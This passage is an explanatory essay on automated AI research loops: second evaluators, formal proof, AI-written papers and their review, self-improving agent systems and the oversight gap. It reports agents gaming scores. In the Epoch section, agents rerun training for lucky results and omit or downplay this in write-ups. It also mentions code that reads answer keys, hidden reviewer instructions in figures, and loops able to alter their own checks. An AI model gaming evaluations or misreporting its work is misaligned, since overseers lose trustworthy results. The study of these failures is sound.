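Planting loopholes in tasks is one way to find out how much a monitor misses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to a set of programming tasks so that software can automatically detect whether an agent has used them. Someone running a loop could do the same and check whether the monitor flags each use. The result would apply to exploits like the planted ones, but an agent might still find a kind nobody had thought of.

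### A second evaluator, built differently

A candidate that exploits one evaluator may fail a second that works differently. The benchmarks in the August study use fixed questions, while Petri generates new situations and follows up over several turns. For two behaviours, the researchers audited methods from across the leaderboard, with 10 as the worst score. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On hidden instructions, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

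In both cases, a method with a middling benchmark score achieved nearly all the improvement that the audit could detect, and higher-scoring methods added little or nothing. With only four methods for each behaviour, the researchers can't tell whether the benefit stopped or became too small to measure. A loop could use such audits to decide when to stop, because further benchmark gains mean little once the second evaluator no longer confirms them.

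A second evaluator is useful only to the extent that its weaknesses differ from the first's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in these Petri tests, and language models also graded some of the benchmarks, so answers in a style that such graders favour could raise both scores. The search also must not use the second evaluator's scores. Once a loop selects candidates by their Petri scores, as Sonnet 5 did with the early version of Opus 4.8, it can overfit to Petri as it would to any other score.

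### Formal proof

In mathematics, a loop can avoid most of these problems by having a proof checker examine every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. Readers have to find any mistakes in the remaining 400 or so themselves.

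A proof checker catches a wrong sign in the middle of a proof because the next step no longer follows. But if the formal theorem statement itself has a wrong sign, or differs from the intended one in some other way, the checker will still accept a correct proof of that different theorem.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone leaves out "greater than 2" when writing it in formal language, the statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A loop that has to prove or disprove the formal version would disprove it at once, and the checker would accept the disproof, but nobody would have learned anything about the conjecture. If the formal version contains contradictory assumptions, any conclusion can be proved from them. Formal languages also have conventions that can surprise a mathematician. In Lean, subtracting 3 from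 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

The theorem statement therefore needs the same protection as any other evaluator. A person should write or check it before the search begins, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. Testing the statement on a few simple cases with known answers can show whether it means what it should. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals whether the agent has added an assumption of its own. Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, which may run to hundreds of pages.

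Formal proof can also help with programs. A proof that a new kernel gives the same output as the old one for every input would rule out stored answers and kernels that do nothing, though someone would still have to measure the speed. Formal proof helps much less with a goal such as making a chatbot more honest, because nobody has a formal definition of honesty that a checker could use.

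## Research questions that no automatic score settles

A proof checker can confirm a proof, and a timer can show which of two kernels is faster, but in the loops described so far, people first decided which theorem or kernel was worth the effort. A loop that does research end to end must also choose its question, find out whether the answer is already known, decide which experiments would settle it, and write up the result. None of these steps produces a score like BPB. If an agent reports that a new kind of layer lowers BPB, the evaluator can confirm the gain, but it can't confirm that the layer is new or that the paper describes it fairly.

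Without an automatic score, a reader has to judge the work, and that judgment is harder to learn from than a score. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, points out that when an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may reflect a poor idea, poor execution or both. Several research groups have therefore given agents a question or a goal and tested only the rest of the work.

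### Reinventing a published method

InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, is scored numerically but requires AI models to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training on text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method from human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

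Epoch measured how much of SDPO's gain each agent achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and it gained some of its score in ways the rules didn't allow. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

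Both agents had inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. Their transcripts show that they knew this would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

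The write-ups also oversold how new the methods were. They gave long explanations of mechanisms that did very little and barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the agents' reasoning showed they had built on it. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A program could catch the reruns by counting training runs, but only a reader who knows the earlier work would notice what the write-ups left out.

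Newer models came out before Epoch finished the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for that name but never mentioned SDPO when describing its method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these runs matched the published result, so the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as finding one.

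The test used only one human method, and Epoch chose one that had succeeded. Many human projects that try to beat a strong method also fail, so the agent's 15% of SDPO's gain can't be read as 15% of what a typical research team would achieve. The misleading write-ups are the more general problem, because anyone who uses such an agent has to check its work.

### Questions with unpublished answers

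Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used no numerical target. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper, then asked that paper's authors to grade the agent's paper like a conference submission. The agent can't have memorised the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

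Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question. It worked in OpenClaw, a harness that runs models from different companies, with $3,000 for its own use, extra money for graphics processors, and full web access.

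The personas paper got a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The engineering was good. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The human authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

The agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and gave up on an idea as soon as it failed one such test. Failing such a weak test is little evidence against an idea. The agent working on tables rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and never tried another, although it had more than four days left. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

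The agents could send drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the flaws that the human graders later found. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

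Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and they published code to reproduce every result. In InnovationEval, by contrast, agents had to report a score, and lucky reruns could raise it. The agents in the Kirgis study had no such score, but this may not fully explain the difference because the models and tasks differed too.

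The researchers repeated the tables task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two questions are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to deliver a paper even if they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They released the reviews, and the logs for the question whose human paper is now public, so that others can judge.

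### What passing peer review shows

These results seem to conflict with the best-known success of automated research. A team submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's paper-writing system, to a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers didn't know which papers came from an AI. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Nature* published results from the upgraded system in March 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story.

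The workshop result shows that an AI system can write a paper that satisfies some reviewers, but it is much weaker evidence that the system does so reliably. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, points out that people chose the research area and which outputs to show.

Peer review is also noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. As Kirgis and colleagues recount, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a paper that deserves rejection has a 20% chance of being accepted, submitting three such papers gives a 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and submitting ten gives an 89% chance. Because an AI system can easily write many papers, an acceptance means little unless the developer also reports how many were rejected.

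Acceptance by a more selective venue would be more impressive, but people have usually helped with the papers that achieved it. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, produced a paper for the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, and people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system whose work led to a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Its makers state that human researchers produced that paper, using the system as a tool, and thoroughly checked and edited it.

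Fujimura avoids the selection problem by reporting every run. In each of five runs, an ordinary coding agent chose its own question, ran the study on a laptop, and revised the paper after a model from another family had rerun the work. AI reviewers that read only the papers judged all five to be at or near workshop level. The person still influenced the work strongly, since the subjects of the papers shifted a great deal during development when Fujimura reworded the short description of the research area.

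### Reading the paper and running the code

The value of such AI reviews depends on what the reviewer can see. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents choose their own ideas and write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, using a simple setup called ResearchArena. One AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, read only the finished papers. The three coding agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and the researchers inspected all the papers themselves.

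| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone (0–10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that didn't match their own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The text-only reviewer gave Claude Code's papers an average score close to the 5.42 that human submissions to ICLR 2025 would average. The reviewers who could see the code gave every agent a lower score. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The models are now several generations old, so the fabrication rates are weak evidence about current models, but the disagreement between the two kinds of review is still informative.

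The text-only reviewer could barely distinguish human-written papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. It gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected papers 5.34. Given the spread of scores in each group, a randomly chosen accepted paper would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average, but this comparison favors them because the conference used their scores to make its decisions.

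*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, tested reviewing on a much larger scale. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks, mostly experiments on small language models. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

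One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews at a cost of $52.65, or about four cents each. Its text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors openly stated the limitation there. If half of all drafts were broken, such an objection would raise the chance that a particular draft was broken only from 50% to 52%.

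A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The tests overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees were therefore good at suggesting what to check, but nobody could tell which criticisms would overturn a conclusion without running the tests.

When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor also read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within fifteen minutes. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, the agent behind a different submission found leaked benchmark answers in its study and withdrew it. Without the leaked answers, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

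Agents were worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof of no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### Whether the ideas are new

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues also had two Gemini models rate 202 of the agents' studies against matched human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for rigour, and the human preprints scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance.

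Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that AI research is more rigorous than human research but has far fewer new concepts. Both claims need qualification. In the underlying study, the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The ratings are also doubtful because the judges read only the text, and in another test in the same study, all 21 text-only judges failed a simple check with scrambled words.

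The gap in novelty was much larger in the agents' most popular subject, continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test the agents had built themselves and went no further.

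This comparison is unfair to the agents, because the human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which select for novelty, and the agents' studies hadn't been filtered this way. The true gap is probably between the small difference in the ratings and the large one here. Still, selection can't easily explain why the agents so rarely proposed a fix for a problem they had found. In the shadow evaluation, too, the agents had reasonable ideas at the start but didn't develop them into anything new.

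### Comparing the checks

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI review of the text | Unclear writing, missing comparisons, claims that go beyond the reported evidence | Invented results, and which flaws are fatal |
| AI review that runs the code | Results that don't match the output, leaked answers, experiments that never ran | Poor questions, and mistakes that the reviewing model shares with the author |
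| Human experts | Poor reasoning, badly chosen data, work that doesn't matter | Anything they have no time to check |
| Independent replication | Results that depend on the original code, data or luck | Whether the result is new or important |

Text review needs so few resources that a loop can use it on every draft, but authors can manipulate it. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes cases in which researchers hid instructions for AI reviewers in published figures.

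A reviewer who runs the code catches more, provided they also examine what it does. A reviewer who only reran the program with the leaked answers would have got 91.7% again. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) shows that the method also works on human research. Its agents ran new experiments on authors' unmodified code and found, for example, that one paper stated a setting its released program does not use.

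Independent replication goes further, because another team writes its own program from the paper's description and collects or chooses its own data. It takes about as many resources as the original experiment, and a failure can be hard to interpret. For example, the models with knowledge of SDPO didn't match its published result, but this was probably due more to their work than to a flaw in SDPO.

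*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that authors submit their code and data first, since reviewers rarely have time to reconstruct experiments from a paper. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) suggests that software should do the mechanical checks and leave significance, novelty and taste to people. This division seems sensible, given how well agents checked results against code and how poorly text-only reviewers judged whole papers. It would save experts' time, but they would still be needed. In the shadow evaluation, both papers were clear rejections even though every result came with code to reproduce it.

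### Better harnesses and newer models

Some researchers expect better software around the models to solve many of these problems. According to 虎嗅网, Cong Lu, a co-creator of The AI Scientist, told *Nature* that the agents in the shadow evaluation had too few guardrails and that a stricter harness would easily fix some of their failures.

A harness can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which models work out unfamiliar games. Its official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. OpenAI changed both, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model produced a sixth as much output, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The agents in the shadow evaluation had a similar weakness. They followed their instructions less and less as the runs went on,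 and both final papers exceeded the page limit. A better memory might have helped.

It is less clear that a harness can supply judgement. In the shadow evaluation, a bug wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, but the papers had the same kinds of flaws. The run in Codex repeated most of them. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the main problems. More hardware didn't help Codex in ResearchArena, where its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it had eight newer graphics processors instead of one older one.

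The argument for newer models is stronger. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the best models, so the scores of 1 and 2 don't mark the current limit. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains from shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable added new ideas to a stronger program. But the contest has a numerical score, so the result shows more inventive search but not better judgement of unscored work.

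Epoch has tested newer models on its own staff's work, which includes planning research projects. An early attempt to automate one researcher's tasks failed on all of them. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the grading criteria on a larger collection of tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong later tested a set of models that included the current leaders and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

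In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found a similar split in abilities that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a person about a week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

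METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff's judgment of the designs partly reflects METR's own needs, but researchers who delegate work to an agent have to make the same kind of judgment.

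The gap may close faster if someone can build a trustworthy automatic reviewer. Models improved quickly at coding and mathematics because developers could train them on answers that a program can check. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer could play the same role for research, since theirs consistently rejected papers that the experts also rejected. But it was never tested on a good paper, so it may reject everything. Training a model on its verdicts would also reward whatever the reviewer wrongly rates highly. The reviewers in ResearchArena, for instance, gave credit for reporting negative results openly, so a model trained on their scores could learn to run small experiments that fail and describe them honestly.

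## When the loop improves AI systems, including itself

If developers trained research agents on an AI reviewer's verdicts, the reviewer's mistakes would shape the agents, and those agents might then help build the next reviewer. Most of the loops described so far don't have this risk, because what they improve isn't used in later searches.

### A product, a model or the agent itself

A variant of autoresearch made Shopify's template software faster. That software doesn't propose experiments, so speeding it up doesn't improve the next search.

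A loop that helps improve the next AI model may benefit from its own work, because that model may later do research. For example, AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models. This feedback is slow because a company has to train, test and release a model before a loop can use it, and people make decisions at every stage.

A loop that edits its own research agent gets feedback much sooner. The agent's harness is ordinary code that an agent can rewrite and test within hours. The search policy $\pi$ is then itself the candidate:

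$$c_{t+1} \sim \pi_t(H_t), \qquad \pi_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_{t+1} & \text{if the loop accepts it} \\ \pi_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. In the two experiments described next, only the harness changes while the language model stays fixed, which limits how much the agent can improve.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for a practical AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a coding test. Their loop starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

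1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents. A high score raises an agent's chance and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Turn the logs of the parent's test attempts into a proposal for one new feature.
3. Have the parent add the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, on about 50 more. The most promising agents attempt up to 200.
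5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a basic file editor. It solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share had risen to 50%. The loop had given the agent a way to view part of a file and replace a single passage. It had also changed the agent so that it attempted each task several times and had a language model pick the best attempt.

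The 50% is a validation score, because the loop used those tasks to choose its agents. A second run, on Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages, shows how much difference this makes. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which consists mostly of tasks the search had not used. About two-thirds of the gain therefore carried over to the full benchmark.

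The new features also worked on a different benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The evidence for transfer in the other direction is weaker. The agent that evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent, which would be a difference of nine tasks out of 200. The starting agent was also deliberately simple, and the final one was about as good as the best open agent designed by people, so much of the progress may have been catching up with what engineers already knew.

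### A research agent that rewrites research agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents solve programming tasks, whereas AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, works on agents that run experiments. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE² as having two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program, a score to improve and a fixed budget in dollars. It tries edits until the money runs out and then returns one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and receives a grade for the new version:

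$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ returns on task $t$, and $r_t$ is that solution's score on private data that $a$ never sees. The tasks involve training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests and improving the harnesses of other agents. A rewrite becomes the new starting point only if it raises $g$. Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade by spending more.

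In eight days the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

The original research agent always edited its best solution so far and put the whole history in every prompt. The final version chooses among five styles of proposal, favouring those that have worked but still trying the others. Every five steps, it takes its best solution and continues in a different style. It also sends the language model short summaries instead of the whole history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter on the researchers' benchmarks. If at least 15% of recent candidates have crashed, it adds up to three recurring error messages to the prompt.

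Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. The final agent matched or beat the production agent on all four. All but one of the benchmarks, which involved improving a physics-based weather model, resembled the search tasks. This is good evidence that the gains hold on unseen tasks, although the weather benchmark is a single task with three runs per agent. The version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four benchmarks, so the later rewrites didn't help everywhere.

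In this run, however, the same production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed every rewrite. It worked on the improved versions but was never replaced by one. The eight days therefore show that a loop can improve a research agent, but not that the improved agent speeds up the loop.

### How to tell whether a loop is getting better at improving

An agent that solves more tasks is not necessarily better at designing agents. To show that a new agent is better at this, researchers have to let the old and new agents each improve the same starting program, with the same language model, budget and evaluator. They also have to repeat the comparison, because any one search can go well or badly by luck.

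Srikanth and colleagues call their version the ignition test. They put the evolved agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and the production agent in charge for three more. All six runs started with the same research agent to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the production agent. Runs led by the evolved agent got close to their final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent, but the researchers consider three runs each too few to draw a conclusion.

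Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, measured the ability to improve more directly. If an improver $M$ starts from a task-solving agent $A_0$ and produces $k$ new agents, then

$$\text{imp@}k(M) = S(A_k^*) - S(A_0)$$

where $A_k^*$ is the best of the new agents according to validation data, and $S$ is the score on held-out tasks. The researchers keep $M$ fixed while it works, so the measure captures its ability at the start.

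Their system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the improver, the procedure that proposes rewrites. The agents first evolved on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The researchers then tested the improvers on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Each improver generated 50 new agents. The original improver had a median gain of zero, improvers from a hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little, and those from the new system produced much better graders. In a control test, nearly all of this benefit came from the improver, and almost none from the task-solving code transferred with it.

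This is the best evidence so far that a loop can learn a general skill of improving agents. Part of the gain may have been easy to achieve, though. The starting grader scored zero because it didn't put its answers in the required format, so an improver that had learned only to fix formats would still have raised the score a lot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues state that they have not established self-accelerating improvement.

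*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses a related measure to guide the search itself. It rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, so an agent with a mediocre score of its own can stay in the search if it tends to produce good successors.

Even a real gain in the ability to improve doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Suppose that the first generation of agents adds a gain $d$ and each later generation adds $\rho$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ generations the total is

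$$d\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose the first generation improves the system by $d$, and each later gain is $\rho$ times the one before. With $\rho = 0.8$, every generation is better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds $5d$. Progress accelerates only if $\rho$ is greater than 1. Nobody has published a series of generations long enough to estimate $\rho$ for a research agent.

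### Faults that accumulate

A developer who relies on a self-improving agent needs to know that the changes did no harm. Suppose that each accepted change has a 2% chance of carrying a fault that nobody notices, such as a weakened permission check. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ changes is

$$1 - (1-0.02)^n$$

which is 87% after 100 changes.

Developers can test the finished agent instead of relying on the checks of each change. This will reveal any fault that lowers the score, however it got in. They can also trace and undo a fault, since systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine record every agent's ancestry. Both remedies depend on someone eventually noticing the fault, and some faults never affect the score. Better checks on each change delay the problem. If they catch nine faults in ten, the chance that at least one gets through falls to 18% after 100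 changes, but rises back to 86% after 1,000.

Some faults also make later ones more likely. A change that disables a safety test lets every later change pass it. AIDE² shows how a loop can become able to change its own checks. One task's private scoring script failed on all its cases whenever a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. The patch was helpful, but a loop that can alter its own scoring could also accept a harmful patch that raises the grade.

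### Checkers with the same blind spots

A second AI system can check the first one's work. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, 1% of faults go undetected. But if the second system misses 70% of the faults the first missed, 7% go undetected.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) expect AI checkers to miss many of the same errors, because the checkers share training data, training methods and often the same underlying model. Their paper, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, is about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In one example, an agent writes ten papers that each give evidence that the agent's successor is safe, but all ten rest on the same theory of how language models behave.

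If each of ten papers had a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. But if the papers share a theory that has a 5% chance of being false, and they are all wrong when it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A reader who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper reports its own uncertainty correctly.

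Using models from different companies should help, and so should a different kind of check, such as running the code. Human reviewers have different weaknesses from models, but they share biases with one another. Developers also train models on human approval, and Bowkis and colleagues point out that this training removes only the errors people notice.

Researchers can measure the overlap by planting faults and counting how many get past both checkers. Bowkis and colleagues propose a larger version, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. Planted faults may not include mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model under test that it is being evaluated.

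### More work than people can review

An autoresearch loop on one graphics processor runs about 2,000 five-minute experiments a week. If it keeps 3% of them, as in the two-day nanochat run, that leaves about 60 changes for people to review. At two hours per change, the reviews would occupy three people full time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. The paper gives reasons why automation could narrow this gap. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments, researchers have more time for checking. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which few human employees would accept. AI tools can also do some of the checking.

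Other effects widen the gap. Agents produce more work that needs checking, and each decision matters more if progress is faster. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to spot errors. They may also use the time they save to make models more capable instead of spending it on oversight. Chan and colleagues don't predict which effects will outweigh the others, but argue that companies should measure them.

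Reviewers can reduce their reading by checking only a sample of changes, or only those that affect permissions, evaluators or safety tests. That works as long as someone can tell which changes those are, which can be difficult. The final AIDE² agent is hard for its makers to interpret, and they don't know which parts matter. For example, it includes a rule against choosing lucky scores, but when they replayed it, they found it had never changed a choice.

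Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, written so that a reader could predict the original findings from them. A second agent would test the condensed studies by trying to make those predictions. Reviewers would have less to read, but the condensed studies could leave out the errors they need to find.

### Questions with no objective test

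More reviewers wouldn't help if nobody could recognise the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues call such problems "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". A task is fuzzy if it has no clear criterion of success, and hard to supervise if people systematically misjudge it. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy but easy to supervise. A fuzzy task that is probably hard to supervise is deciding whether experiments on small models show that a much more capable model is safe.

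Alignment research involves many judgment calls because researchers can't safely test whether a dangerous model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and must judge how much it reveals about the model they want to release. Anthropic's automated-researcher studies avoided part of this problem by giving agents a numerical score, but people still had to decide whether the score measured the right thing.

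Bowkis and colleagues answer the objection that science has always relied on fallible judgement by arguing that mistakes can be corrected this way only when failures are safe. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, and experiments eventually corrected them. But if a developer discovers that a safety assessment was too optimistic only after releasing the model, the damage may already be done.

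Researchers might train agents to do this work well in two ways. One is to train them on related questions with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to harder work. But researchers can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the harder work. The other is to split a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge, or to have two AI systems debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods don't handle evidence with shared errors well.

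Their argument doesn't assume that agents sabotage the research on purpose. It concerns future systems and doesn't include an experiment, and they acknowledge that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch. Two of the tests they propose could provide empirical evidence. One gives agents the records of finished projects whose results are too recent for the models to know. In the other, non-experts judge work with AI help, and experts who know the right answer check their verdicts.

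### Changes that a capability score misses

A coding benchmark measures whether an agent solves coding tasks, so the agent's score may stay the same or even rise if a rewrite also makes it more willing to ignore restrictions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify such a flaw over successive generations if its benchmark doesn't cover safety. They ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

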